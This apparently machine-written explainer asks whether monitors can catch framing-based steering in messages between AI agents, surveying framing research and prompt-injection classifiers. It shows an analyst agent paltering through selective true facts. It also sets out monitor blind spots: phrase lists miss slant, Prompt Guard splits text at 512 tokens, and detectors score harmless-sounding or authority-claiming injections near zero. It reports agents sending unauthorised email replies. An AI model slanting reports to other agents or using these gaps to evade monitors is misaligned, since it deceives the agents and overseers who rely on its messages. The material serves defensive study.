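# Can monitors detect framing-based influence in messages between AI agents?

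## How can a message influence an AI agent without giving it an instruction?

Framing-based influence is a change in a reader's position or choice that comes from the selection, order, emphasis or wording of a message, and not from an instruction or a false claim. Communication researchers have studied it for decades in news coverage and opinion polls. It now matters for software too, because AI systems write to each other. One system might read fifty documents and pass a paragraph to another, which acts on it without opening the documents. The first system can do a lot to steer the outcome while staying truthful. Could a program that reads such messages detect the steering, and would the methods researchers built for news help?

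### Agents, pipelines and monitors

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and exchanging text with other agents. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of agents that leak private data after reading software documentation, describes an agent's work as a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. A planner interprets the current state of the task and picks the next step, and a tool such as a terminal or a browser executes it. The agent takes in text from other agents at the observing stage, along with all its other input.

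A pipeline is a chain or network of agents in which one agent's output is another's input. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) built a chain of three agents that judged whether Taiwanese voters should recall an official. Each agent passed its verdict and a short reason to the next, and every agent also had the official evidence in full. An agent that receives only another agent's summary has no evidence to check it against.

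A monitor is a program or model that reads messages between agents and flags some of them. An injection filter is a narrower tool, a classifier or phrase list that looks for instructions hidden in text an agent reads. Meta publishes a well-known family of these classifiers, and its documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines prompt injection as untrusted input that makes a model execute unintended instructions. According to a separate page, *Prompt Guard 2*, the classifier reads a single piece of text and labels it benign or malicious. The sample injection on the page for an earlier version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, is a polite request to recommend one product over all others. A message that only described the product's good points would contain no instruction for the filter to find.

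### Six facts about a supplier

Suppose an analyst agent has looked into a supplier and writes to a purchasing agent, which will decide whether to sign a contract. The analyst has found three facts in the supplier's favour: it is 12% cheaper than the current supplier, it delivers in 5 days, and it includes 2 years of support. The analyst has also found three facts against it: it had 3 outages last quarter, its contract has a 36-month lock-in, and 25% of its reference customers (the clients it names to vouch for it) have left.

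A neutral message could alternate between the two sides:

> The supplier is 12% cheaper than the current one. It had 3 outages last quarter. It delivers in 5 days. Its contract has a 36-month lock-in. It includes 2 years of support. It has lost 25% of its reference customers.

A slanted message could run like this:

> The supplier is 12% cheaper than the current one. It delivers in 5 days and includes 2 years of support. There were some service interruptions last quarter, and the contract is multi-year.

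Every sentence in both messages is true. The slanted message contains no instruction and doesn't recommend the supplier. But a purchasing agent that reads only that message cannot know that a quarter of the reference customers left, and it may well take "multi-year" to mean two years.

The example copies the design of a test for language models in *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026). The test has 160 scenarios, each with three favourable and three adverse facts. Models summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with something to promote. In one scenario, an insurance plan had a yearly out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 and no out-of-network cover except in listed emergencies. The promotional summary described these as "just $8,900" and an "emergency safety net".

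Giannouris and colleagues measure five ways of slanting true facts: which facts are included, how much text each side gets, which side comes first, whether numbers are kept, and how favourably each fact is worded. The slanted supplier message uses all five. Its selection of facts is cruder than what models usually write, because even the promotional summaries in the experiment kept 98.5% of the adverse facts. Those summaries were slanted mostly through order and wording, so a check for missing facts would have passed most of them.

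Slant is a consistent lean towards one side, measured against a stated reference point. The neutral message above counts as neutral by convention, because it includes all six facts and all the numbers and alternates between the two sides. It still opens with the price and leaves the departed customers until last. A buyer who thinks that a supplier losing a quarter of its references outweighs any discount could fairly say that the message favours the supplier. Readers therefore need to agree on what a balanced message would look like before they can judge whether another message is slanted.

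### Frames, agendas and stance

The vocabulary for all this comes from research on people, and it is untidy. Druckman (2001) observed that the terms "frame" and "framing" usually escape precise and consistent definition. The definition that serves best here is that of the political communication scholar Robert Entman. For Entman (1993), in *Framing*, a writer frames a subject by picking out certain parts of it and making those parts more salient than the rest, so as to promote one or more of four things:

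- a definition of the problem
- an account of its cause
- a moral judgement
- a remedy.

"Salient" means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and US support for the other side as the solution.

A text doesn't have to do all four. The slanted supplier message makes the decision about cost and speed, and so implies a remedy, signing the contract, without stating it. If the analyst had led with the outages and the departed customers, the message would have been about risk, even though it drew on the same file.

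Entman cautions that the presence of a frame doesn't guarantee influence, because salience depends on the reader's existing ideas as well as on the text. Detecting a frame in a message therefore doesn't show that it influenced the purchasing agent.

Frames come in two broad kinds. One, equivalence framing, puts the same fact in different words. In the classic demonstration, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, subjects chose between programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Entman reports that 72% chose a programme that would save 200 people over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the experimenters described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. In the supplier case, an equivalent pair would be "25% of reference customers have left" and "75% of reference customers have stayed".

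Emphasis framing highlights some true considerations about an issue over others. For example, a health campaign can warn that smoking endangers the smoker, or that second-hand smoke endangers the smoker's family (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025, *Computational frame analysis revisited*). A message that leads with the supplier's price instead of its reliability also uses emphasis framing. About nine in ten frames in political communication experiments are emphasis frames, according to Brugman (2025), *Equivalence and emphasis frames*.

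Some scholars prefer not to call emphasis framing "framing". Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, argue that a message about financial risks and one about social consequences differ in content, not presentation, and that a concept broad enough to cover both would include most of persuasion. Kunjar and colleagues respond that strictly equivalent wordings capture too little of what journalists do.

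The broader usage of "framing", which includes the selection of facts, seems right for messages between agents, since an analyst that summarizes a file in a paragraph has to choose which facts to include. But under this usage every summary involves some framing, so a monitor that flagged all framing would flag every summary.

Brugman points out that the logically equal wordings used in equivalence framing can still carry different information, because the speaker's choice between them hints at what the speaker thinks. A purchasing agent that views the supplier more favourably after reading "75% have stayed" may be correctly inferring that the analyst's text favours the deal.

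Agenda-setting influences which matters a reader treats as important, rather than what the reader thinks of them. For Scheufele and Tewksbury, agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue at all, while framing affects how they think about it. Suppose the analyst's weekly notes always compare suppliers on price and never mention security. The purchasing agent might come to rank suppliers by price without changing its opinion of any of them.

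Maxwell McCombs, one of the founders of agenda-setting research, regards framing as a refined version of agenda-setting, but many others disagree. The practical difference for a monitor is that agenda-setting works through the amount and placement of coverage over time, so it may be invisible in any one message.

All of these are ways of moving a stance, which is the position for or against something that an agent expresses or acts on. To measure one, researchers use a stance probe, a fixed question that they put to the agent outside its task. The experiment in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) shows how a careful probe works. After each round of messages the agent faces a question with seven answers, from one end of the scale to the other. The experimenters don't simply record the answer it picks. They take the probability that the model assigns to each answer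 and average:

stance = Σ pₖ × (k − 1) / 6

Here pₖ is the probability of answer k, and the score runs from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully for). A model that splits its probability evenly between the fifth and sixth answers scores 0.75. The score can show small shifts that a single answer would hide. It measures how the model responds to a question, but doesn't establish whether a "belief" lies behind the response.

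Shifts in an agent's position often don't show in what it writes. Hsu and colleagues showed the first agent in their chain ten public comments about the recall. Its stance moved towards the side that the comments favoured, yet only 4.9% of its written reasons restated a claim from them. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, agents also rarely mentioned the changes that the probe detected. Both experiments show that an agent's position can change without its saying so, but neither isolates framing, because the comments in the first contained opinions and claims and the persuaders in the second argued openly.

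### Instructions, lies and open argument

A small change could turn the analyst's message from framing into an instruction or a false claim. "Approve this supplier and skip the reference check" is an instruction, which injection filters are designed to catch. "The supplier had no outages last quarter" is a false claim, which anyone with the service record can refute.

"I recommend this supplier, because the saving outweighs the outages" is an open argument. The advice may be bad, but the purchasing agent can see both the conclusion and the reason for it, weigh them, and reject the advice. Giannouris and colleagues also don't treat a recommendation as a failure, provided that the summary presents the benefits and drawbacks faithfully.

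Two annotators also compared 50 pairs of summaries, with the full set of facts in front of them, to test whether readers can tell persuasive from misleading. For the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, 80% of judgements picked the promotional summary as more likely to prompt the action the institution wanted, and 56% picked it as giving a more favourable impression than the facts warranted. For the 25 lowest-scoring pairs, the figures were 50% and 14%. The test is small, but persuasive and misleading do seem to be separate qualities.

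Psychologists call the human version of the slanted message paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, which is passive, and from lying by commission, which uses a false statement. The slanted supplier message combines paltering with omission.

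Framing-based influence is a broader category than either, because it doesn't require intent to mislead. A model that habitually puts good news first could produce the same text as one instructed to close the deal. Framing can also be helpful, as when a summary puts a serious safety defect at the top. A monitor should therefore flag slant rather than all framing, which again requires a reference point.

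### Measuring how well a monitor does

Imagine 100 messages, of which human readers have judged 20 to be slanted and 80 harmless. A monitor reads them all and flags 24.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, 14 out of 24, or 0.58. Recall is the share of slanted messages that the monitor flags, 14 out of 20, or 0.70. A monitor can raise one by letting the other fall; for example, it would have perfect recall if it flagged every message. Researchers therefore often combine the two in F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here F1 is 0.64.

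The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the monitor flags, 10 out of 80, or 0.125. Harmless messages outnumber slanted ones four to one, so even this modest rate lowers precision by making 10 of the 24 flags wrong.

Simple accuracy would flatter this monitor. It is right about 84 messages in 100, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 80. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two coders beyond what chance would give, and the human readers and the monitor can stand in as the two coders. If the monitor scattered its 24 flags at random, the two would agree that a message is slanted 4.8% of the time (0.24 × 0.20) and that it is harmless 60.8% of the time (0.76 × 0.80), which makes 65.6% in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved above that level, divided by the most that was possible:

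(0.84 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a monitor that never flags anything gets exactly 0. When Giannouris and colleagues checked their automatic matching of sentences to facts by hand, the manual and automatic results agreed on 97.8% of 600 decisions. Because most sentences don't mention most facts, chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.881.

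The remaining measure, AUROC, applies to monitors that give each message a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen slanted message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. With 20 slanted and 80 harmless messages, there are 1,600 pairs of one slanted and one harmless message. If the slanted message scores higher in 1,280 of them, with no ties, AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a message, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. But for the same reason, an operator can't tell from a good AUROC how many false alarms to expect once the monitor is running.

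## Does framing change what the receiving agent thinks or does?

A monitor for framing is worth building only if framing influences the agents that read it, and it clearly can. In experiments, many models choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, especially models that answer without reasoning first. Fewer experiments test text that one agent wrote for another, and very few measure what the receiving agent then does, rather than how it answers a questionnaire.

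### One choice in two wordings

The most striking result comes from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which asked 82 models to imagine that everyone alive must pick option A or option B. Everyone who picks A survives, but those who pick B survive only if at least half of everyone picks B. One version of the question first guarantees that A is safe, then gives the condition under which a B voter dies. The other describes the result for the group, saying that the B voters die if most people pick A and everyone lives if most pick B. Each model answered each version 20 times with a single letter. The models picked B in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

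All 11 model families shifted toward B, but by very different amounts. The three Mistral models went from never picking B to always picking it, and the 18 GPT models went from 9% to 71%. The three DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%, which could be chance.

Wang and Zhang check case by case that the survival rules match in the two texts. But only the first text explicitly states that A voters survive whatever happens, and only the second explicitly states that everyone lives if B wins, so the experiment mixes equivalence framing with some emphasis framing. The game also involves predicting what others will do, and a model that assumes everyone else is reading the cooperative version has some reason to expect more votes for B. The gap of 64.5 points is real, but it is not a good estimate of the usual effect of rewording a sentence.

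*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) stayed closer to the classic disease problem. Six models chose between a safe option, which keeps a third of 600 units for certain, and a gamble that keeps all of them or none. The units were people in an outbreak, money in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm or hectares in a wildfire. Each scenario was worded once in terms of what would be saved and once in terms of what would be lost. When the models had nothing else to read, every one picked the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points.

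The models could then read more before choosing. Seven cards described the two options' costs, timing, reliability and so on, and a model could open at most two, three or four of them. The table gives the gap between the two wordings, in percentage points, at each limit.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
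| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Reading more made most of the models less sensitive to the wording, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini still had gaps of 28 to 66 points, and GPT-4o-mini was more sensitive to the wording with four cards than with none.

Chandramouli and Gernand give three reasons why even the improvements may overstate how well the models resist framing. Most of the cards count against the gamble, so a model that opens them has a reason to play safe under either wording. The cards also describe outcomes both as kept and as lost, which undoes some of the framing. Finally, the prompt had a different format when there were no cards, which could account for part of the first drop.

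The result also depended on the exact wording. GPT-4o-mini's gap varied by 35 to 48 points between paraphrases whenever it had cards to read. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from a single text, about an outbreak in which 400 people will die. That text closely resembles the textbook problem, so the models may have been reacting to its familiarity from training data, or to the mention of deaths.

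In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested framing in ordinary advice, which is closer to a purchasing decision than a gamble over lives is. They wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, careers and consumer rights, each in two versions, one giving the chance of success and the other the matching chance of failure. They then asked seven models whether to go ahead, with "yes", "no" and "uncertain" as the possible answers. The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of matched cases. Only 0.63% flipped between "yes" and "no". The other changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure.

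That matters in a pipeline because a purchasing agent that returns "uncertain" might pass the contract to a person, while one that returns "no" rejects it. The wording also affected perceived risk most when the odds were poor. At a 20% chance of success, the failure wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.11 at an 80% chance. So a sender gains the most from favorable wording when the option it is promoting is unlikely to succeed.

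Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on three of the models. When the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. That is about the rate at which answers changed when the models got an identical prompt twice. Telling the models to look past the wording only lowered the share to 22.8%.

A pipeline could therefore neutralise some equivalence framing without detecting it. For example, it could require the analyst to report both that 25% of reference customers have left and that 75% have stayed. But this rule only works for figures with an obvious complement, and it doesn't help when the sender has buried or left out a fact.

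### Do reasoning models resist framing?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) seems to contradict much of this. Ge and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between pairs of gambles, and the models fell into two clusters. Conversational models, which answer directly, were sensitive to gain and loss framing and to which gamble came first. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, barely reacted to either and tended to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. Ge and colleagues also compared open models with closely related models that had extra training in reasoning. The models with extra training consistently fell into the reasoning cluster, which suggests that training for mathematical reasoning causes the difference.

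The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the models with the largest gaps mostly weren't reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand tested only direct answers, and switched off Gemini's thinking step to get them. In Wang and Zhang's trials with thinking enabled, the share picking B rose from 0.3% to 25.4% between the two versions of the voting game, a gap of 25 points. Without thinking, it rose from 5.4% to 81.1%, a gap of 76 points. This comparison is exploratory, and other differences between the models could explain part of the difference, but it fits what Ge and colleagues found.

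The effect of framing also depends on the kind of question. The gambles in Ge and colleagues' study have a best answer by average payoff, and a model that calculates the averages will find it however the question is worded. In the disease problem, the calculation doesn't favor either option, because saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving 600 have the same average outcome. Arithmetic also can't show whether a 40% chance of success justifies a career change.

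Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears in both studies, was in the cluster of models insensitive to framing with gambles, but it changed its advice in 33% of Zhang and colleagues' matched cases, as did GPT-5. In a smaller retest with more conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 14%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o-mini. Since models' advice changes about 7% of the time even when the framing doesn't, framing may have had only a modest effect on Gemini in the retest.

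Framing may also mean different things in the two studies. Ge and colleagues' formula counts a model as consistent if its preference flips when gains turn into losses. That is the right test if the loss version replaces a chance of winning $100 with a chance of losing $100, but that replacement changes the payoffs, which equivalence framing keeps the same. A model could pass this test and still prefer an option described as "75% have stayed" to the same option described as "25% have left".

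Reasoning therefore probably protects an agent more when calculation can settle the question than when the agent must weigh unlike things. In the supplier decision, the agent must weigh three outages against a percentage discount, and nothing in the file shows how to convert one into the other.

Most of the models named in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. The direct-answer results are a poor guide to the newest agents, which mostly run on reasoning models. The results may still apply to the small, fast models that pipelines use for routine steps.

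### From answers to actions

*CAVEAT* (2026) offers better evidence on behaviour than multiple-choice tests do, because it studied agents that operate a computer to shop. It gave agents two equally weighted preferences, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life, and changed only the order in which the request mentioned them. When preference A came first, 45 of 50 runs bought the product that was best on A among those the agent had inspected. When B came first, 41 of 50 bought the one that was best on B. The agents' explanations called the first preference the user's priority, although the request set none.

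This is emphasis through order alone, and it decided what the agents bought. The text in the experiment was the user's own request. People often mention the important thing first, so inferring priority from the order of a request is reasonable, though the agents were far too confident in that guess. The experiment did not test whether an agent would read a colleague's report, such as an analyst's report that opens with the price, in the same way.

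Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, found a much smaller effect on a simulated household robot. They reworded its instructions to hint at a correct or an incorrect reading of the task, without changing the task. The robot's planner, GPT-4.1 mini, completed 53% to 58% of the work with the helpful wordings and 49% to 53% with the unhelpful ones, depending on where the hint appeared in the instruction. It also revised its plans slightly more often with the unhelpful wordings.

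In the main part of the study, nine open models answered questions in law, medicine and finance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored 70% to 90% when the wording named the right answer, 55% to 62% when it was neutral, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong answer. These are leading questions, though, and one that names a wrong answer is closer to a false suggestion than to a slanted selection of facts. The experiment is more useful as evidence that the wording of a text can affect a plan and then the resulting movement, though the effect becomes much weaker along the way.

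### Notes from an overworked agent

Unlike these experiments, *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a study published in the newsletter Free Systems, included some text from another agent. The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had it summarise a technical document for a manager. Half the agents got clear feedback and quick approval. The other half did five or six rounds of revision while the manager rejected adequate work without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was and the threat of replacement, then gave every agent a survey of political attitudes. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

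Repetitive work made the agents more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, and their responses changed most on whether society needs radical restructuring. Pay and treatment made no big difference.

The shifts were small in absolute terms, around 2% to 5% of a seven-point scale, or a third of a point at most. The largest standardised effect was a Cohen's d of -0.6, for Sonnet 4.5. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and 0.6 is conventionally considered medium to large. A shift of a third of a point can be that large in standardised terms only because the agents' answers varied little from one session to the next.

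In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked agents to write a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. The notes almost always described the working conditions and rarely touched on politics. New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the job. Those with notes from overworked predecessors still moved, on average, towards the same sceptical attitudes.

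The study's text gives no figure for this second shift, and the researchers describe the follow-up as preliminary. They also saw clear signs in some of the agents' writing that the models knew they were in an experiment, and they warn against sweeping conclusions from one early study whose effects differed between models. They describe the agents as playing a role that the situation suggests, and don't claim that the agents hold real political views. Such a role could still affect how an agent handles an insurance claim or a shortlist of job applicants, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether it does.

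A note about tedious revisions shifted the reader's stance on a subject that the note didn't mention, so a monitor searching for political content would have found nothing. In Hsu and colleagues' recall experiment, there was a similar gap between what influenced the first agent and the reasons it wrote down.

Still, the study can't separate the effect of framing from the effect of content, because the overworked agents and the lucky ones had experienced different events and reported different facts. Some notes also gave advice. One by Gemini 3 Pro gently instructed its successor to look for "mechanisms of recourse" in any new environment. To isolate framing, an experimenter would have to hold the events fixed and vary only how the notes described them, for example by writing two notes about the same five rejections, one presenting them as a grievance and the other as a lesson in precision.

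### When the sender argues openly

Experiments on open persuasion go further, using senders that don't hide their goals. These experiments are mainly useful for estimating how much an agent's stance can change at all.

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, paired two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One, the target, played one of 3,309 human personas, each built from a respondent to a large American survey. The other was instructed to make the target's beliefs more extreme over a 30-turn conversation. Every five turns, the researchers gave the target a questionnaire, which they kept out of the conversation's history so that it couldn't affect later replies.

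The influencer pushed either a belief that the target already valued or one that it cared little about, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Compared with a neutral conversation on the same belief, both approaches led targets to rate the belief as more important, feel warmer towards its supporters than its opponents, offer more money and time for it, and become more willing to go to war over it. The effect was stronger on every measure when the target already valued the belief.

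A target that offered more money might only have been copying a number from the conversation, since the influencer's instructions stated that it would give $10,000 a month and 80 hours a week to the cause. Seckin and colleagues tested for this by asking about two other beliefs. Answers about a related belief rose along with answers about the belief under discussion, while answers about an unrelated, unimportant belief stayed low. This makes blind copying less likely, though a target could still have applied the influencer's extreme level of commitment to anything that sounded similar.

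The main pattern also appeared in a repeat with another small model, Qwen3-8B. The result is weak evidence about framing itself, because the influencer argued openly and in one condition could make unsupported claims. It is also weak evidence about current agents, since 8-billion-parameter models are small even by 2024 standards. The money was also hypothetical. The finding most likely to generalise is that a message works better when it builds on something the reader already favours. If so, a slanted report about the supplier would influence a purchasing agent more if the agent had standing orders to cut costs.

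Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, ran a group discussion among 50 agents running on a Llama 3.2 model, in which every agent could read the others' stances and reasons. Up to ten of the agents held a fixed stance of "strongly agree", scored as +2 on a scale from -2 to +2. The rest started between -1 and +1 and could move one step in each of ten rounds. The table gives the average movement of these neutral agents.

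| Topic | No biased agents | 2 biased agents | 10 biased agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.91 |
| Climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.92 |

Even with no biased agents (first column), the neutral agents drifted well towards agreement on three of the four topics, so the raw figures overstate the biased minority's effect. Subtracting the drift leaves an effect of about 1.1 to 1.5 points with ten biased agents, which is still large on a scale four points long. With two biased agents the effect is small, and on climate it disappears. The biased agents always pushed in the direction of the drift, and Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge that pushing the other way might be harder.

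They also measured how closely the neutral agents' written reasons came to resemble those of the biased agents, and concluded that the neutral agents adopted the minority's rhetoric more fully than its position. If so, a monitor that read only the text would overestimate how far the agents agreed. But the comparison is weak because text similarity and a five-step opinion scale have no common unit. The experiment also doesn't test framing, since every message carried an explicit stance label and an agent could adopt other agents' stances without noticing how they had presented the issue.

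*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) comes closer to framing because its senders are people who weren't writing for a machine. It uses 107 contentious issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand arguments and quotations for and against. Models answered a neutral question about each issue with no arguments, a balanced set, a three-to-one set, or an entirely one-sided set. Five models answered on all the issues, and four more answered on the ten that divided the first five most.

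All nine models shifted towards the arguments they were given on many issues. When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to remove historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only the arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only the arguments against.

Triedman and Shmatikov sum this up in an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100, on which the five models scored between 5 and 7 over the full set. The scores look low partly because the formula counts a shift only if it reverses the model's most common answer. Many stances were also firm to begin with. In 39% of model-issue combinations, the model took the same side at least 95% of the time before it read anything.

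Their most telling result for pipelines is that a single dissenting argument can change a model's answer. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it opposed the law in every trial. When one favourable argument was added, it opposed the law in 6.7% of trials. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a lone dissenting argument moved their answers by more than 50%.

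Each of these arguments is open advocacy, but the experimenters chose which ones the model would see, just as the analyst chooses what to include when it condenses a file into a paragraph. An upstream agent could have reversed the answer by dropping the one favourable argument from its summary, without writing a biased word. So this is decent evidence that selection works, at least on the stated opinions of models from 2024 and 2025. It doesn't show how much selection would achieve with plain facts like the outages and the lock-in, which don't argue for a conclusion.

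Balanced material also had effects. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control 83% of the time when it had nothing to read, but its refusals on contested topics disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even equal numbers for and against. On a few issues, the arguments backfired. One-sided arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12% more favourable to a ban. Such reversals were mostly small, and for Claude Opus 4 they partly reflect its refusals in the baseline, but they mean a monitor can't always tell from a message's slant which way its reader will move.

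## Do keyword and injection filters catch framed messages?

Keyword and injection filters probably don't catch framed messages, except by accident. They look for instructions, and a slanted message made of true facts doesn't contain any. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, so this conclusion is based on how the filters work and how they handle similar text, such as politely worded instructions and false claims about the task.

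### Phrase lists

The simplest filter is a list of phrases. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one to search the web for hidden instructions to AI systems. They collected examples from research papers, blogs and industry reports, and picked out recurring patterns, such as telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. They swapped in alternative verbs and nouns to get 3,963 phrases. A standard algorithm can check a page for all of these in one pass, which made it practical to search 1.2 billion web addresses.

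The search produced 31,206 matches, of which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 as injections, a precision of 0.49. The false matches included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Phrase lists can still find many crude attacks because people copy each other, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed cases. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task directly. But a search for override phrases will find mostly overrides, so it can't show how many pages influence AI systems in other ways.

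The slanted supplier message wouldn't match anything on such a list. An operator could add promotional words, like the "just" in "just $8,900", but these also appear in many harmless messages.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier can detect more than exact phrases. It learns from labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, then scores new text. Meta trained one such classifier, Prompt Guard 2, on a large corpus of known attacks. It processes at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so an operator has to split a longer report and score each piece separately. It would therefore miss any slant that comes from the balance between parts of a report.

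The supplier message is short enough to fit, but it falls outside the classifier's scope. The model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to succeed. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for commands that seem out of place, but Meta dropped it from the second version. The slanted message is benign by either definition, so a classifier that passed it would be working as intended.

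Good classifiers catch most planted instructions. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the text that tools return to agents. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless outputs, the best detector caught 82% of planted instructions in one agent benchmark and all of them in another. Other detectors' results varied widely between benchmarks. PIGuard, for example, caught 95% in a benchmark that overlapped with its training data but 2% in one of the agent benchmarks.

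Liu traced this to the form of the training examples. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in one test, but only as short standalone prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of those it had been trained on and 56% of the others. A classifier that often misses instructions it was trained on when they appear in a new setting is unlikely to detect slant, which its training never covered.

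Some newer guardrails replace the classifier with a language model that follows written rules. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, checks tool results by separating planted instructions from ordinary source material, and it allows uncertain cases. It checks user messages by the behaviour they request, not by isolated keywords or tone. These rules are sensible ways to limit false alarms, but they would let the supplier message through, because it requests nothing and influences its reader through what it includes and how it is worded.

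### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested classifiers on 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the reader's AI assistant already had authority to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, it made an ordinary request or mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email used the override language that classifiers learn to detect.

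The first Prompt Guard separated framed from neutral emails with an AUROC of 0.43, and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. Both are close to chance, which is 0.5, and the first classifier rated the neutral email higher than the framed one slightly more often than not.

This test was hard in one respect, because the classifiers saw only the email, and whether the claimed authority is real depends on what the user has authorised. A monitor that reads only the supplier message has the same problem because it can't check the analyst's file, which also mentions departed customers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and argue that no fixed rule can separate all such cases.

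The clause also had little effect on the agents that read it. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the difference the classifiers missed barely changed this agent's behaviour. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained further to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority and 85.1% of the neutral ones. Its training evidently didn't teach it to stay within the user's request.

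### Instructions in harmless words

A detector could react to harmful content, or to an instruction in a document that should only supply information. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) separated these two causes by giving three detectors harmful and harmless-sounding instructions, alone and inside ordinary documents. The table gives the average score on a scale from 0 (benign) to 1 (attack).

| Detector | Harmful, alone | Harmful, in a document | Harmless-sounding, alone | Harmless-sounding, in a document |
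|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

All three detectors scored harmless-sounding instructions in documents close to zero, though these are real injections. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content rather than the structure of an injection. This conclusion fits the larger Prompt Guard 2 model best. ProtectAI's detector scored the harmless-sounding instructions higher than the harmful ones when they stood alone, but close to zero inside a document. In a follow-up, its scores for the same instructions averaged 0.007 when 600 characters of coherent text surrounded them, and 0.600 with neutral padding of the same length.

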